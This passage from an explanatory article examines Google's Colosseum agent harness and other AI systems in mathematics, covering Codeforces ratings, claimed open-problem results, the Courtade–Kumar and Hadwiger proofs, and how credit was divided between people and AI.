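Lin and colleagues also tried Colosseum on 222 problems from Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests. The problems came from contests held between April and October 2025, and all had an estimated difficulty above 1500. The grading was much more reliable than on TCS-Bench, because a C++ program counted as a solution only if it passed all of the contest's hidden tests.

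The agents planned a program much as they would a proof. For one problem, the plan had four mathematical and algorithmic sections, and a fifth in which an agent wrote the program. Lin and colleagues added one tool, which compiled the program and ran it on the public examples and on test inputs the model made up. If the program failed or was too slow, it went back for revision.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Colosseum solved 218 of the 222 problems. It missed four, so it must have solved at least 22 of the 26 problems with an estimated difficulty of 3400 or more. Without the added tool, the agents could not run their programs first, but Colosseum still solved 213.

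Lin and colleagues convert these results into ratings of 4263 and 3918. They use a formula for the probability that a contestant with rating *x* solves a problem of difficulty *r*:

1 / (1 + 10^((*r* − *x*) / 400))

A contestant whose rating equals a problem's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. Someone rated 400 points higher solves it 10 times out of 11. Colosseum's rating is the *x* for which the formula predicts the number of problems it solved. When a system solves nearly every problem, solving a few more changes the rating a lot, and here five more added 345 points. Lin and colleagues do not present the rating as an official contestant rating, and the number of problems solved is easier to interpret.

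The test doesn't show how much Colosseum helped, because Lin and colleagues don't report how many of the 222 problems Gemini 3.1 Pro solves on its own. The model might already solve most of them. Solutions to them had also been public for about a year when the paper appeared.

### Which parts of the procedure help?

The Colosseum paper has only two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to measure what it contributes. Running the programs raised the number of Codeforces problems solved by five. Having a second model choose between proofs, rather than relying on the first model's own verifier, raised the TCS-Bench score by 6.3 percentage points.

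Lin and colleagues did not test the effect of removing the readiness gate, the merging in groups or the shared notes. All three address real problems, but the results don't show whether the gate saves work or whether a simpler procedure would do as well.

Paparas and colleagues' results, published in August, also predate Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, which people can now use with /teamwork. GPT-5.6 Pro was already within three points of Colosseum without Google's harness, so a newer model may well score above 71% on its own.

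A more recent benchmark would be a better test for these models. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 398 tasks from 138 papers at two 2026 conferences, so the proofs have had less time to enter the models' training data. It gives models access to the earlier work that each paper cites but withholds the proof, and also the algorithm when finding one is part of the task.

### What Google has made public

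In August, Paparas and colleagues still called Colosseum "an internal harness". Lin and colleagues then reported that its workflow had become part of /teamwork.

It is unclear how much of the research version subscribers get. Lin and colleagues published only shortened prompts and did not list the group sizes they used on open problems. They also did not say whether Long Proof can run a problem on two models and choose between the proofs, as Colosseum did to reach 71%. For someone who runs the pattern once, the relevant scores are 54% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55% with 3.7 Flash.

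## Which open problems have the agents solved, and which known theorems have they checked?

In its August post, Google said its agents had solved seven open problems and named four of them. The other three are probably in the Colosseum paper by Lin and colleagues, which describes seven results, including those four.

| Problem | What the agents produced | What others had done |
|---|---|---|
| Knuth's cycles | Proofs that two simple constructions work for every even size | Solved the problem with more complicated constructions |
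| Sparse optimization | A limit on what fast algorithms can guarantee, if a certain hypothesis holds | Conjectured this limit in 2021 |
| Quantization | A simpler way to compress vectors, with a better error guarantee | Published a two-stage method |
| Prefix-matrix factorizations | A lower bound on the cost | Proved two stronger bounds at about the same time |
| Coresets | A proof that a smaller sample is enough | Designed the sampling method |
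| Embeddings | A nearly optimal lower bound on the length of a vector | Proved a weaker bound |
| Erdős's unit distances | A draft proof that follows a known approach | Disproved the conjecture, using an OpenAI model |

Google credited these results to its agents working with Gemini 3.7 Flash. But Lin and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the base model for their open research problems, so most of the credit probably belongs to 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have helped with later steps, such as checking a proof in Lean.

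The results also came from the research version of Colosseum, not from the Long Proof pattern that subscribers can use.

### Knuth's cycles

Imagine a lock with three dials, each numbered from 0 to *m* − 1. A move turns one dial forward by one, and a dial at *m* − 1 goes back to 0. With *m* = 3, the lock has 27 combinations. Each combination allows three moves, for a total of 81.

The task is to find three tours of the lock, each of which visits every combination exactly once and returns to its start. No two tours may include the same move from the same combination, so together they use all 81 moves. Mathematicians call the combinations vertices, the moves arcs and the tours directed Hamiltonian cycles.

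The obvious idea is for each tour to turn only its own dial. This fails because the tour is back where it started after *m* moves. A tour that works has to switch between dials, as this one does for *m* = 3:

| First dial | Combinations, in order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 022, 002, 000, 001, 011, 012, 010, 020, 021 |
| 1 | 121, 101, 111, 112, 122, 102, 100, 110, 120 |
| 2 | 220, 221, 201, 202, 200, 210, 211, 212, 222, then back to 022 |

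At 000, this tour turns the third dial, so the second tour must turn one of the other two dials there, and the third tour must turn the remaining one.

#### How other people solved it first

Donald Knuth came across the problem while writing about Hamiltonian cycles for *The Art of Computer Programming*, as he explains in *Claude's Cycles* (2026). The case *m* = 2 was already known to be impossible. Knuth solved *m* = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers used a computer to find solutions for every *m* from 4 to 16, but they had no general rule.

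Stappers gave the problem to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. He restarted it after errors and kept reminding it to record its progress. After about an hour, on its 31st attempt, Claude found a rule that works for every odd *m*. The rule depends on the remainder after dividing the sum of the three dials by *m*.

| Remainder | Condition | First tour turns | Second tour turns | Third tour turns |
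|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Second dial at *m* − 1 | First dial | Second dial | Third dial |
| 0 | Otherwise | Third dial | Second dial | First dial |
| *m* − 1 | First dial at 0 | Third dial | Second dial | First dial |
| *m* − 1 | Otherwise | Second dial | Third dial | First dial |
| Any other | First dial at *m* − 1 | Third dial | First dial | Second dial |
| Any other | Otherwise | Second dial | First dial | Third dial |

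Every row contains all three dials, so the tours never make the same move. The hard part is proving that each tour is a single loop through all *m*³ combinations. Knuth proved this himself, and by March 4 Kim Morrison had formalized his proof in Lean.

The rule fails for even *m*, as the first tour illustrates. While the first dial is at 0, the third dial advances by two from each combination with remainder 0 to the next. With five positions, it shows 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1 at those combinations, which covers every position. With six, it would show only 3, 5 and 1, and the first dial would turn after the tour had visited only half of the combinations it needed.

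Ho Boon Suan used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to find a complicated rule for even *m* from 8 upward, and GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page proof of it. By March 6, Knuth considered the even case settled.

That same month, Park (2026), in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus*, independently proved that a solution exists for every *m* from 3 upward, and formalized the construction in Lean. Park also found a reason why even *m* is harder. In the simplest starting arrangement, each tour turns only its own dial, which gives 48 short loops for *m* = 4. One way to improve this is to exchange moves between two tours so that both still consist of complete loops. For even *m*, these exchanges never change whether the total number of loops is odd or even. A solution has three loops, so this method cannot reach one from 48. For odd *m*, five exchanges are enough to reach a solution.

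#### What Google's agents added

The agents worked on the narrower question of whether a much simpler rule works for every even *m*. Keston Aquino-Michaels had found the rule using GPT and Claude together, and had checked it by computer up to *m* = 2000, where the lock has 8 billion combinations, but testing can't cover every even number. Lin and colleagues report that Colosseum wrote a 46-page draft proof that the rule always works, and a 75-page draft for a second simple rule.

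The agents produced new proofs about simpler constructions. Google's announcement that its agents had "solved" Knuth's conjecture is misleading, because the conjecture had been settled months earlier. The length of the proofs doesn't show that they are deep, since GPT-5.4 Pro's proof for a more complicated rule took only 14 pages.

Of the four problems that Google named in August, this is the only one for which it mentioned a check in Lean. Such a check is strong evidence that the proof is correct, provided the formal statement matches the problem. The statement is fairly easy to inspect because it only has to describe the three kinds of move and the three loops. Google DeepMind's *Claude's Cycles*, an entry in a collection of conjectures written in Lean, contains a public version, but it still describes the even case as open, which is out of date. Google did not say whether its Lean check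 covered both rules.

### Prefix-matrix factorizations

The problem is how accurately someone can publish running totals while protecting individuals' privacy. Suppose a clinic reports its total flu cases so far at the end of each day. To hide whether any particular person was ill, it could add random noise to each day's count before summing the counts, but the noise would then build up in the later totals.

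A better method also counts cases in blocks of two days, four days, eight days and so on, and adds noise to each block. The total after seven days is then the block for days 1–4, plus the block for days 5–6, plus day 7, so it contains three noisy numbers instead of seven. But each patient now affects several counts, so each count needs more noise.

Let *Q* be the matrix that turns *n* daily counts into *n* running totals. It has ones on and below the diagonal, and zeros above it. Methods like the clinic's correspond to ways of writing *Q* as a product *AB*, where *B* specifies what to count and *A* specifies how to combine the noisy counts. The cost of a method is the product of two numbers:

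- the largest length of a row of *A*, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which measures how much noise builds up in one total
- the largest sum of absolute values in a column of *B*, which measures how strongly one patient can affect the counts.

For about a million time steps (2²⁰), summing the individual noisy counts gives an error factor of 1,024, while using blocks gives at most 21^1.5, or about 96. With *n* time steps, the block method's error factor grows like (log *n*)^1.5. The open question was whether another choice of *A* and *B* could make the factor much smaller, perhaps by using negative entries that cancel.

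*Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that this is impossible if every entry is 0 or 1. For arbitrary entries, researchers could show only that the cost is at least of order log *n*. In *A Near-Optimal Lower Bound for Prefix-Matrix Factorizations* (2026), Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff raised this lower bound to (log *n* / log log *n*)^1.5, which is close to the cost of the block method because log log *n* grows very slowly. They proved it by finding a minimum contribution from blocks of each length and adding these up.

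An automated system based on Gemini found the proof, and the three researchers verified it and made minor revisions. They sent the result to Bulanek and colleagues, who proved a stronger bound with an AI system from UCLA. Bhowmik and Hasan went further in *Costs of Arbitrary Real Matrix Factorizations for Pure-DP Continual Counting* (2026), proving that the cost must grow like (log *n*)^1.5. The block method is therefore as good as possible, up to a constant factor.

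Bhowmik and Hasan published a complete answer in July, before Google's announcement. All three bounds apply only to methods that factor the matrix in this way. The best possible error for private running totals in general is still unknown.

### Sparse optimization

Suppose an estate agent has data on thousands of features of houses and wants to predict prices from only a few of them. Finding the best formula with, say, ten features can take impractically long. Fast algorithms therefore use more than ten features to match that formula's accuracy, and the question is how many more they need.

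The number of features needed depends on the condition number κ, which is large when some features carry nearly the same information, such as floor area and number of rooms. If the target is *k* features, early methods needed about *k*κ² to guarantee a good result. In 2021, Axiotis and Sviridenko reduced this to about *k*κ. With *k* = 10 and κ = 100, this reduces the number from 100,000 to 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

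Axiotis and Sviridenko conjectured that no fast algorithm could improve the power of κ any further, not even to κ^0.99. Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff (2026) proved this in *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares*, assuming that the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis says that no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish between two kinds of network in which every member has the same total strength of connections. In the first kind, some group of a given size keeps nearly all its connections inside the group. In the second, every group of that size has nearly all its connections to outsiders.

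The proof turns each network into a prediction problem with one feature per member. If the network contains a closely connected group, a formula that uses only that group's features has a low error. Otherwise, every formula of about that size has a noticeably higher error. An algorithm that broke the κ limit could therefore distinguish the two kinds of network, which contradicts the hypothesis.

Lin and colleagues prove the limit for least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. This is a special case of the problem in the conjecture, so the limit also applies to any general algorithm. The proof does depend on the hypothesis, however. The three researchers checked the proof themselves and edited it for clarity.

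### Quantization, coresets and embeddings

The other three new results improve on known bounds or methods. Lin and colleagues summarize them in the Colosseum paper, and Google researchers have also written a separate paper on each.

**Quantization** means storing numbers with fewer bits. Language models use long lists of numbers, called vectors, and often compute the inner product of two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The goal is to compress a vector so that inner products stay accurate on average. Earlier researchers achieved a very small error by compressing the vector, then compressing the remaining error in a second stage. The new method needs only one stage. Its guaranteed error bound still falls by a factor of four with each extra bit per entry, and is about 5.9 times smaller than the earlier bound. Google called this "provable LLM quantization",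 but the theorem covers vectors in general, and compressing models is only one of its uses.

**Coresets** are small weighted samples that stand in for a large dataset. Here the task is to find a flat surface close to a cloud of data points, and the sample should give nearly the right error for every possible surface. When the error is the sum of the *p*th powers of the distances, for *p* greater than 2, the earlier bound on the sample size grew like 1/ε^*p*, where ε is the allowed relative error. The agents reduced this to 1/ε² by finding a better proof for the same sampling method. For *p* = 4 and an allowed error of 10%, this factor falls from 10,000 to 100.

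**Embeddings** are vectors that represent items such as documents, so that a search engine can compare them with a query. Some systems store several vectors per document and use the one that best matches the query. Storing a single vector would be simpler, but it may have to be very long to give nearly the same scores. For documents with *m* vectors each and an allowed error of ε, a length of *m* raised to a power of order 1/ε² is enough. Earlier work showed that the power must be at least about 1/ε. The agents increased this lower bound to almost 1/ε², so the single vector can't be made much shorter in the worst case.

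### Erdős's unit distances

Only one of the seven problems is famous. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points give four such pairs if they are the corners of a unit square, and five if they are the corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, more slowly than *n*^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1.

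An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in 2026, and a group of mathematicians simplified and verified its argument. Lin and colleagues then ran Colosseum on the same problem, using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Colosseum produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea, based on number theory.

This is a rediscovery rather than a solution to an open problem. It is still impressive if the agents found the idea independently, because mathematicians had missed it for decades. But the people who set up the run already knew that the conjecture was false. If their instructions pointed the agents toward a counterexample, the agents would not have had to try proving the conjecture. Lin and colleagues do not report what the agents were told about this, or whether anyone has verified the whole draft.

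### How significant are these problems?

Google described the seven problems as coming from "top venues (FOCS, JMLR)", a theory conference and a machine-learning journal. Other papers published there raised some of the questions, but this does not mean that either venue has accepted Google's answers.

Specialists cared about several of the problems. Axiotis and Sviridenko stated theirs as a formal conjecture, which stayed open for five years. *Improved Error Bounds* calls the general lower bound for running totals "elusive", and three groups obtained one within a short time of each other. Knuth was delighted by Claude's solution for odd *m*, but that solution came before Google's work.

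Two of the problems came from the researchers' own work. David Woodruff, who co-led the Colosseum project, had co-written the paper with the earlier coreset bound. Rajesh Jayaram wrote the paper with the earlier embedding bounds and co-wrote the one that improved them. Both were well placed to choose important questions that the agents had a reasonable chance of answering, and a system that picked its own problems might do worse.

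The six new results look like good specialist research that fills gaps in active fields. They are much less significant than the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, or than Google's later proof of the three-dimensional Hadwiger conjecture, which Leiphone reports had been open for almost 70 years.

The checking is also uneven. For sparse optimization and running totals, the people who vouched for the proofs wrote the papers themselves. Their expertise makes their checks worth more than a verdict from Colosseum's own reviewers, but the checks are not independent. OpenAI was stricter in August, when it published ten results in similar fields and, as Lin and colleagues note, included a Lean certificate with each.

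### Deep Review and checking other people's proofs

Most mathematical papers have no Lean proof, and writing one can take far longer than reading the paper. An AI reviewer that reads ordinary prose, such as Google Research's Deep Review, is quicker.

The published trials tested a tool with a similar purpose, Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT). They are only indirect evidence about Deep Review, because it is unclear how much the two tools have in common. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) describes a first trial at the STOC 2026 conference, in which authors could use PAT to look for mistakes in their papers before submitting them.

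A larger trial followed in January 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The tool reviewed about 4,500 papers in 12 days and usually returned comments within about half an hour. Only the authors saw them, so the comments could not influence the conference's own reviewers. The organizers then surveyed the authors. A survey can show whether authors found the comments useful, but measuring how many errors the tool missed requires papers with known mistakes, since the authors may not know about the missed errors either.

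ICLR, another machine-learning conference that offered it, warned authors that the tool can flag correct statements as wrong and overlook real flaws. Overlooked flaws are more dangerous for anyone checking a proof, because authors can investigate and dismiss a false alarm but get no warning about an error the tool misses.

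## How was the work divided between people and agents in two recent proofs?

In the fall of 2026, Google researchers and outside mathematicians published proofs of two well-known conjectures and included a statement about the use of AI with each proof. For the Courtade–Kumar conjecture in information theory, people supplied the strategy and AI agents worked out most of the proof. For Hadwiger's covering conjecture in three dimensions, an AI system found the proof with little guidance, and people checked it and improved the write-up.

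### The Courtade–Kumar conjecture

Suppose a clerk copies a long row of coin flips and gets each coin wrong with probability *p*. Someone who has the original row may write down one yes-or-no fact about it, such as whether the first coin shows heads or whether most of the coins do. In 2013, Thomas Courtade and Gowtham Kumar conjectured that no such fact gives more information about the clerk's copy than the result of a single coin.

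In symbols, the conjecture is

I(*g*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ 1 − H₂(*p*).

Here *X* is the original row, *Y* is the copy, and *g* is a rule that turns a row into a 0 or a 1. The entropy H₂(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) measures the uncertainty about an event with probability *p*. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The left side is the mutual information, the amount by which seeing *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *g*(*X*). If *g* returns the value of a single coin, the two sides are equal.

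With *p* = 0.1, a single coin gives 0.531 bits. The majority of three coins gives 0.457 bits, and whether two coins match gives 0.320 bits.

The conjecture covers every rule and every length of row. Rows of seven coins allow 2¹²⁸ rules, and Courtade and Kumar ran numerical checks only up to that length. The hardest case is a clerk who makes very few mistakes, because the copy then reveals almost everything about the result of any rule. At *p* = 0.001, the copy reveals less than 0.01 bits more about a single coin than about whether two coins match, compared with 0.21 bits more at *p* = 0.1.

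Before 2026, mathematicians had proved the conjecture only for part of the range, such as very noisy copies. *Dictators are most informative* (Vu and Tran, 2026) notes that a 2022 monograph called it "one of the most important open problems in information theory". A "dictator" is a rule that depends on only one coin.

### How the problem shrinks to one inequality

Google's proof appears in *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (Chen, Gohari and colleagues, 2026). Three of its seven authors work at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and four at Google, including Vahab Mirrokni, who presented /teamwork in November.

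The proof follows the uncertainty about *g*(*X*) as the clerk makes more errors. This uncertainty is zero for a perfect copy and grows with the error rate. For a balanced rule, one that gives 1 for exactly half of all rows, the conjecture means that the uncertainty is always at least as large as it is for a single coin. The argument has four steps.

1. For each possible copy, calculate the probability that *g*(*X*) = 1.
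2. Compare copies that differ in one coin. If their probabilities are *u* and *w*, the pair adds ½(*u* − *w*)(J(*w*) − J(*u*)) to the rate at which uncertainty grows, where J(*t*) = log₂((1 − *t*)/*t*). The contribution is zero if *u* = *w* and increases as they move apart.
3. Divide the copies into two halves according to the last coin. The total rate is the average of the rates within the halves, plus the average contribution of the pairs with one copy in each half.
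4. Suppose a formula A(*m*, *e*) gives a minimum rate for rows of some length, where *m* is the average probability and *e* is the average uncertainty. The formula also works for rows with one more coin if the pairs across the two halves contribute enough.

Step 4 requires a local inequality:

ζ(*a*, *b*, *e*, *f*) ≥ A((*a* + *b*)/2, (*e* + *f*)/2) − ½[A(*a*, *e*) + A(*b*, *f*)].

The two halves have average probabilities *a* and *b* and average uncertainties *e* and *f*. The left side, ζ, is the smallest average contribution that pairs across the halves can make, given those four numbers. The inequality no longer depends on the length of the row, so proving it covers every length.

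The inequality is still difficult because ζ is the solution to a minimization problem. Finding ζ can require choosing five pairs of probabilities and a weight for each pair, which makes 14 variables.

The three Hong Kong researchers had published this method in 2025. They had also proposed a formula for A and shown that its local inequality would settle the conjecture for balanced rules. They could not prove the inequality and left it as a conjecture of their own.

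### What the agents and the Hong Kong team contributed

Two of the Google researchers, Adel Javanmard and David Woodruff, had already published partial results on the problem. The Google team then ran Gemini in Stellar Colosseum, the harness behind the Long Proof pattern, and Gemini found counterexamples to a more general version of the Hong Kong team's conjecture. The counterexamples did not disprove the main version, but they showed that proving it would require stronger lower bounds on ζ.

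Google sent the counterexamples to the Hong Kong team, and the two groups began to work together. The Hong Kong team supplied a formula for A that also works for unbalanced rules. It takes the larger of the value from the 2025 formula and the value from a new formula that accounts for an unbalanced rule's lower initial uncertainty. The team also provided one of the main lower bounds on ζ and gave the agents feedback throughout.

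The agents led the work of dividing the possible values of *a*, *b*, *e* and *f* into regions and finding an argument for each. Near the edges, where some quantities shrink to zero or grow without limit, the proof uses algebraic estimates. It covers much of the rest with small boxes and checks each one by interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if *x* is between 0.4 and 0.5, then *x*² − *x* + 1 is between 0.66 and 0.85, so it is positive throughout that range.

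Chen and colleagues write that AI generated the "overwhelming majority of the novel ideas and results" in the paper, which may be true by number but understates the importance of the human ideas. People contributed the reduction to a local inequality and the formula for A, which gave the agents a precise problem to solve. Without these, there would have been no regions to divide. In some phases, people also had to tell the agents which variables to use or which estimates were still missing.

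Chen and colleagues report that the model went from balanced to unbalanced rules "entirely without human input", but they also report that the Hong Kong team supplied the formula for the unbalanced case. Presumably the model worked alone on the proof once it had the formula.

It is also hard to credit the result to one model or harness. The authors do not say which version of Gemini they used, and some of them used models from Anthropic and OpenAI for further ideas and checks. Some of Colosseum's features for collaborating with the agents were still available only within Google.

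Several AI models helped formalize the proof in Lean. The formalization covers both the written argument and the numerical calculations. This is especially valuable because the paper is more than 100 pages long and relies on box calculations that no referee could repeat by hand.

### Other proofs of the same conjecture

Chen and colleagues were one of three groups that submitted proofs on September 21 and 22, 2026. Vu and Tran, the second group, had agreed with them to post at the same time. The third proof is in *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond* (Mahdavifar and Beirami, 2026).

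Kramer and Saglam had finished the much shorter proof in *On the most informative Boolean function under noise* (2026) by September 20, according to the dated versions in their public repository. OpenAI released two more proofs on October 6. Matthew Ho and a collaborator also shared an outline and some Lean files with Chen and colleagues, but had not yet written up their argument.

| Proof | AI used | What the people did | Lean check |
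|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini in Colosseum, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Supplied the strategy, the formula for A and a main lower bound | Yes |
| Vu and Tran | ChatGPT | Formulated the approach | None reported |
| Mahdavifar and Beirami | Generative AI systems | Gave high-level direction and feedback, and reviewed the result | Yes |
| Kramer and Saglam | GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Worked interactively with the models | Yes, by Mahdavifar and Beirami |

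Kramer and Saglam avoided the box calculations by proving a stronger statement. Let μ be the probability that the rule gives 1. They showed that the mutual information is at most

Q = (1 − 2*p*)² H₂(μ) − [(1 − 2*p*)² − (1 − H₂(*p*))] · 4μ(1 − μ),

and that Q is never more than 1 − H₂(*p*). For a balanced rule the two are equal, and for an unbalanced one Q can be much smaller. Take the rule "both of the first two coins show heads", for which μ = ¼. With *p* = 0.1, the true information is 0.397 bits, Q is 0.437 and the original bound is 0.531.

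The stronger statement is easier to prove because it suits induction, which uses the result for shorter rows to prove it for longer ones. Fixing one coin leaves a rule on the remaining coins, and that rule is often unbalanced even if the original was balanced. Q accounts for this imbalance, which the original bound does not. Kramer and Saglam could therefore remove the coins one at a time, choosing a suitable coin at each step.

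These rival proofs make it less likely that the problem needed a large team of agents. Two people working interactively with two models found what looks like the simplest argument. By September 2026, several leading models could apparently solve the problem if researchers knew what to ask them.

Human groundwork also mattered in the rival proofs. Mahdavifar and Beirami use results from the Hong Kong team's 2025 paper and describe its framework as the closest predecessor of their own proof. Vu had been a postdoctoral researcher under Chandra Nair, one of the Hong Kong authors, and thanks him for introducing the problem and sharing ideas about it. Kramer and Saglam's proof owes less to the Hong Kong framework because its induction does not follow the growth of uncertainty.

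### Hadwiger's covering conjecture in three dimensions

A convex body is a solid without dents or holes, such as a ball, a cube or a pyramid. In 1957, Hugo Hadwiger conjectured that eight smaller copies of any such body can cover it. The copies may overlap and stick out, but they must face the same way as the original. A cube needs all eight, because each copy can contain only one of its corners.

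Friedrich Levi proved in 1955 that the corresponding number for flat shapes is four. In three dimensions, mathematicians had gradually reduced the number from 34 to 14. *Hadwiger's Covering Conjecture in Three Dimensions* (Aiger, Har-Peled and Žužić, November 30, 2026) proves that eight copies suffice.

The proof replaces the covering problem with an equivalent one about light, which Vladimir Boltyanski introduced in 1960. A direction lights a point on a body's surface if a short step from the point in that direction leads into the interior. The number of copies needed to cover the body equals the number of directions needed to light its whole surface, so the task is to find eight directions that together light it.

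#### Two directions light almost everything

A line that passes through the body's interior in a given direction enters at one point of the surface and leaves at another. That direction lights the entry point, and the opposite direction lights the exit point.

Only the points where a line of sight touches the body without entering its interior remain dark. These points form the shadow boundary, the body's outline from that viewpoint. For a globe seen from above the North Pole, the shadow boundary is the equator. For almost every viewing direction, the shadow boundary is a single closed curve, and six directions remain to light it.

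#### Six directions light the rest

Aiger and colleagues measure the curve in units that depend on the body. In every direction, the longest straight segment that fits inside the body counts as length 2, so each edge of a 10-centimeter cube has length 2.

With this ruler, any arc shorter than 2 fits inside a smaller copy of the body, so a single direction lights the whole arc. If the arc is divided into tiny steps, each step is a small fraction of the body's longest segment in that direction, and these fractions add up to less than 1. Because the body is convex, combining those segments in the same proportions places the whole arc inside a copy of the body scaled by the sum of the fractions.

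If the whole shadow boundary is shorter than 12, it can be cut into six equal arcs, each shorter than 2. Six directions light the arcs and two light everything else, for a total of eight.

#### Some outline is shorter than 12

The remaining step is to find a viewpoint from which the outline is short enough. Stretching or slanting a body does not change how many copies it needs, so the proof first puts the body into a convenient shape. After this change, a length measured with the special ruler is never more than the ordinary length.

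For a solid with flat faces, the outline's ordinary length, averaged over all viewpoints, is four times the mean width. The mean width is the average distance between two parallel planes that just enclose the solid. Results from the 1990s imply that the mean width here is at most 3, so the average length is at most 12.

The mean width is exactly 3 only if the original body was a cube or a slanted or stretched cube. Eight copies cover those bodies directly. For every other body with flat faces, the average outline length is below 12, so the outline from at least one viewpoint must be shorter than 12. Aiger and colleagues extend this to curved bodies by enclosing them in solids with more and more faces.

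A cube shows how tight the argument is. From a typical viewpoint, its outline is a hexagon with six edges of length 2, which total exactly 12.

### "Minimal human steering"

Aiger and colleagues credit the discovery to an experimental Google harness running Gemini 4 Carbon, with "minimal human steering" from Dror Aiger and Goran Žužić, who both work at Google. An agentic harness running the same model wrote the Lean proof. Leiphone reports that the proof has 13,725 lines across 34 files and leaves no step unproved.

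All three authors then checked the mathematics and prepared the paper. They say they spent "real effort and time" improving the AI's write-up. Sariel Har-Peled, of the University of Illinois, is the only author from outside Google.

They do not name /teamwork. Leiphone also notes that Google has not officially labeled the proof a standard /teamwork run, although Leiphone sees a direct technical connection with Long Proof. The result is therefore evidence of what Gemini 4 Carbon can do in a research harness, and only indirect evidence about the command available to subscribers.

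It is hard to judge how minimal the "minimal" steering was, because the paper does not describe it. Almost all the ingredients of the proof were already known, and the discovery was that they fit together. A one-sentence suggestion to look for a short shadow boundary, for example, would have been a large part of the solution. Nothing indicates that anyone made such a suggestion, but a published record of the prompts would settle whether anyone did.

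A related result from September came with such a record. Hadwiger's conjecture is that 2*ᵈ* copies are enough in *d* dimensions, but for large *d* the best proven bounds were close to 4*ᵈ*. *Fractional illumination and the optimal exponential rate in Hadwiger's covering conjecture* (Gorodzha, 2026) reduced the bound to roughly 2*ᵈ* times *d* log *d*. The new bound is useful only when *d* is large, so it does not settle the three-dimensional case.

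Gorodzha found the main argument in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro and published the full conversation. By Gorodzha's account, nobody told the model how to approach the proof. It reached one of the paper's two main theorems while working toward a different goal, and reached the other when later asked to tackle the full conjecture.

### Does "collaboration with human experts" describe both proofs?

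*From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) divides AI-assisted research into four stages: formulating the problem, finding a solution, verifying it and explaining it to people. It recommends that authors disclose how they used AI at each stage, because the phrase "AI-discovered mathematics" hides large differences in that use.

The division of work in the two Google proofs differed most in the first two stages, formulating the problem and searching for a proof. For Courtade–Kumar, specialists turned the conjecture into a problem that the agents could work on, and intervened again during the search. For Hadwiger, a useful reformulation had been in the literature since 1960, and the paper reports almost no human intervention in the search. Most of the human work it describes came afterward.

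Mirrokni's phrase fits the Courtade–Kumar proof well. It would also be technically true of the Hadwiger proof, because experts checked and rewrote it. But Google's August wording, "autonomous teams of AI agents", better describes the search for the Hadwiger proof, which appeared 17 days after Mirrokni's November post. Because "collaboration" can cover both cases, the word gives a mathematician little idea of how much expertise a /teamwork project would require.

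The Hadwiger proof shows that agents can sometimes solve a well-known problem with very little human steering. How often this happens is unclear without knowing how many problems Google tried the same way and failed to solve.

### Who gets the credit?

Both Google papers list only people as authors, although AI produced most of the mathematics in one and discovered the proof in the other. OpenAI named the company as the author of its two Courtade–Kumar proofs. Readers can't tell from either kind of author list who had which idea, so the statements on AI use matter more.

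Earlier work also deserves credit for both proofs. The Hong Kong team's most important contribution was its 2025 method, which predates the collaboration with Google and so isn't among the new ideas in the September paper. The Hadwiger proof also depends on decades of work in geometry, which it cites step by step.

Being first means less when several groups finish within days of each other. Kramer and Saglam could point to dated files, and Vu and Tran's agreement with Chen and colleagues avoided a race to post. If AI keeps shortening the time between a promising idea and a finished proof, such near-ties will probably become common.

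### Is solving a famous problem enough?

On September 11, 2026, ten days before the first Courtade–Kumar preprints, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, criticized AI companies' approach to the subject in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, who include Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that the companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

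The proxy used to be good because a mathematician who spent years on a famous problem usually developed new methods and could teach them to others, even if the problem stayed open. An AI system can produce a proof without anyone gaining that knowledge.

The Hadwiger paper largely answers this objection for its own result. Its main argument is short enough for a patient reader to follow, and it explains why the argument works only in three dimensions. In four dimensions, the shadow boundary is a surface instead of a curve, so it can't be cut into short arcs. The paper also says that nobody yet knows whether seven copies are enough for every body except the cube and its slanted or stretched versions.

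Chen and colleagues wrote a separate introduction to the reduction and the main lower bounds, from which a reader can learn why the local inequality is enough to prove the conjecture. It is much harder to explain why the inequality itself is true, because the proof uses different arguments in different regions and leaves many of the boxes to a computer. Kramer and Saglam's proof gives more insight into why its result is true, because the induction relies on a single formula, Q.

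Other papers have added to what is known about the problem. *Stability of the Courtade-Kumar inequality* (Vu and Tran, 2026) shows that any rule that does almost as well as reporting a single coin must nearly always agree with one that reports a single coin. Mahdavifar and Beirami studied rules that record several bits. With eight or more bits, reporting one coin per bit is not always best, because rules built from error-correcting codes can do better. They conjecture that it remains best for two to seven bits, and they disclose that AI systems produced the detailed derivations in their paper.

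The medalists also objected to how companies choose problems, and good exposition does not answer that objection. In an earlier paper on AI-assisted research, Google researchers had named the Courtade–Kumar conjecture as an open problem they were trying to solve with AI, which is close to the practice the medalists criticized. In Google's defense, Javanmard and Woodruff had worked on the mathematics themselves, and the collaboration began when the team shared its counterexamples with the specialists.

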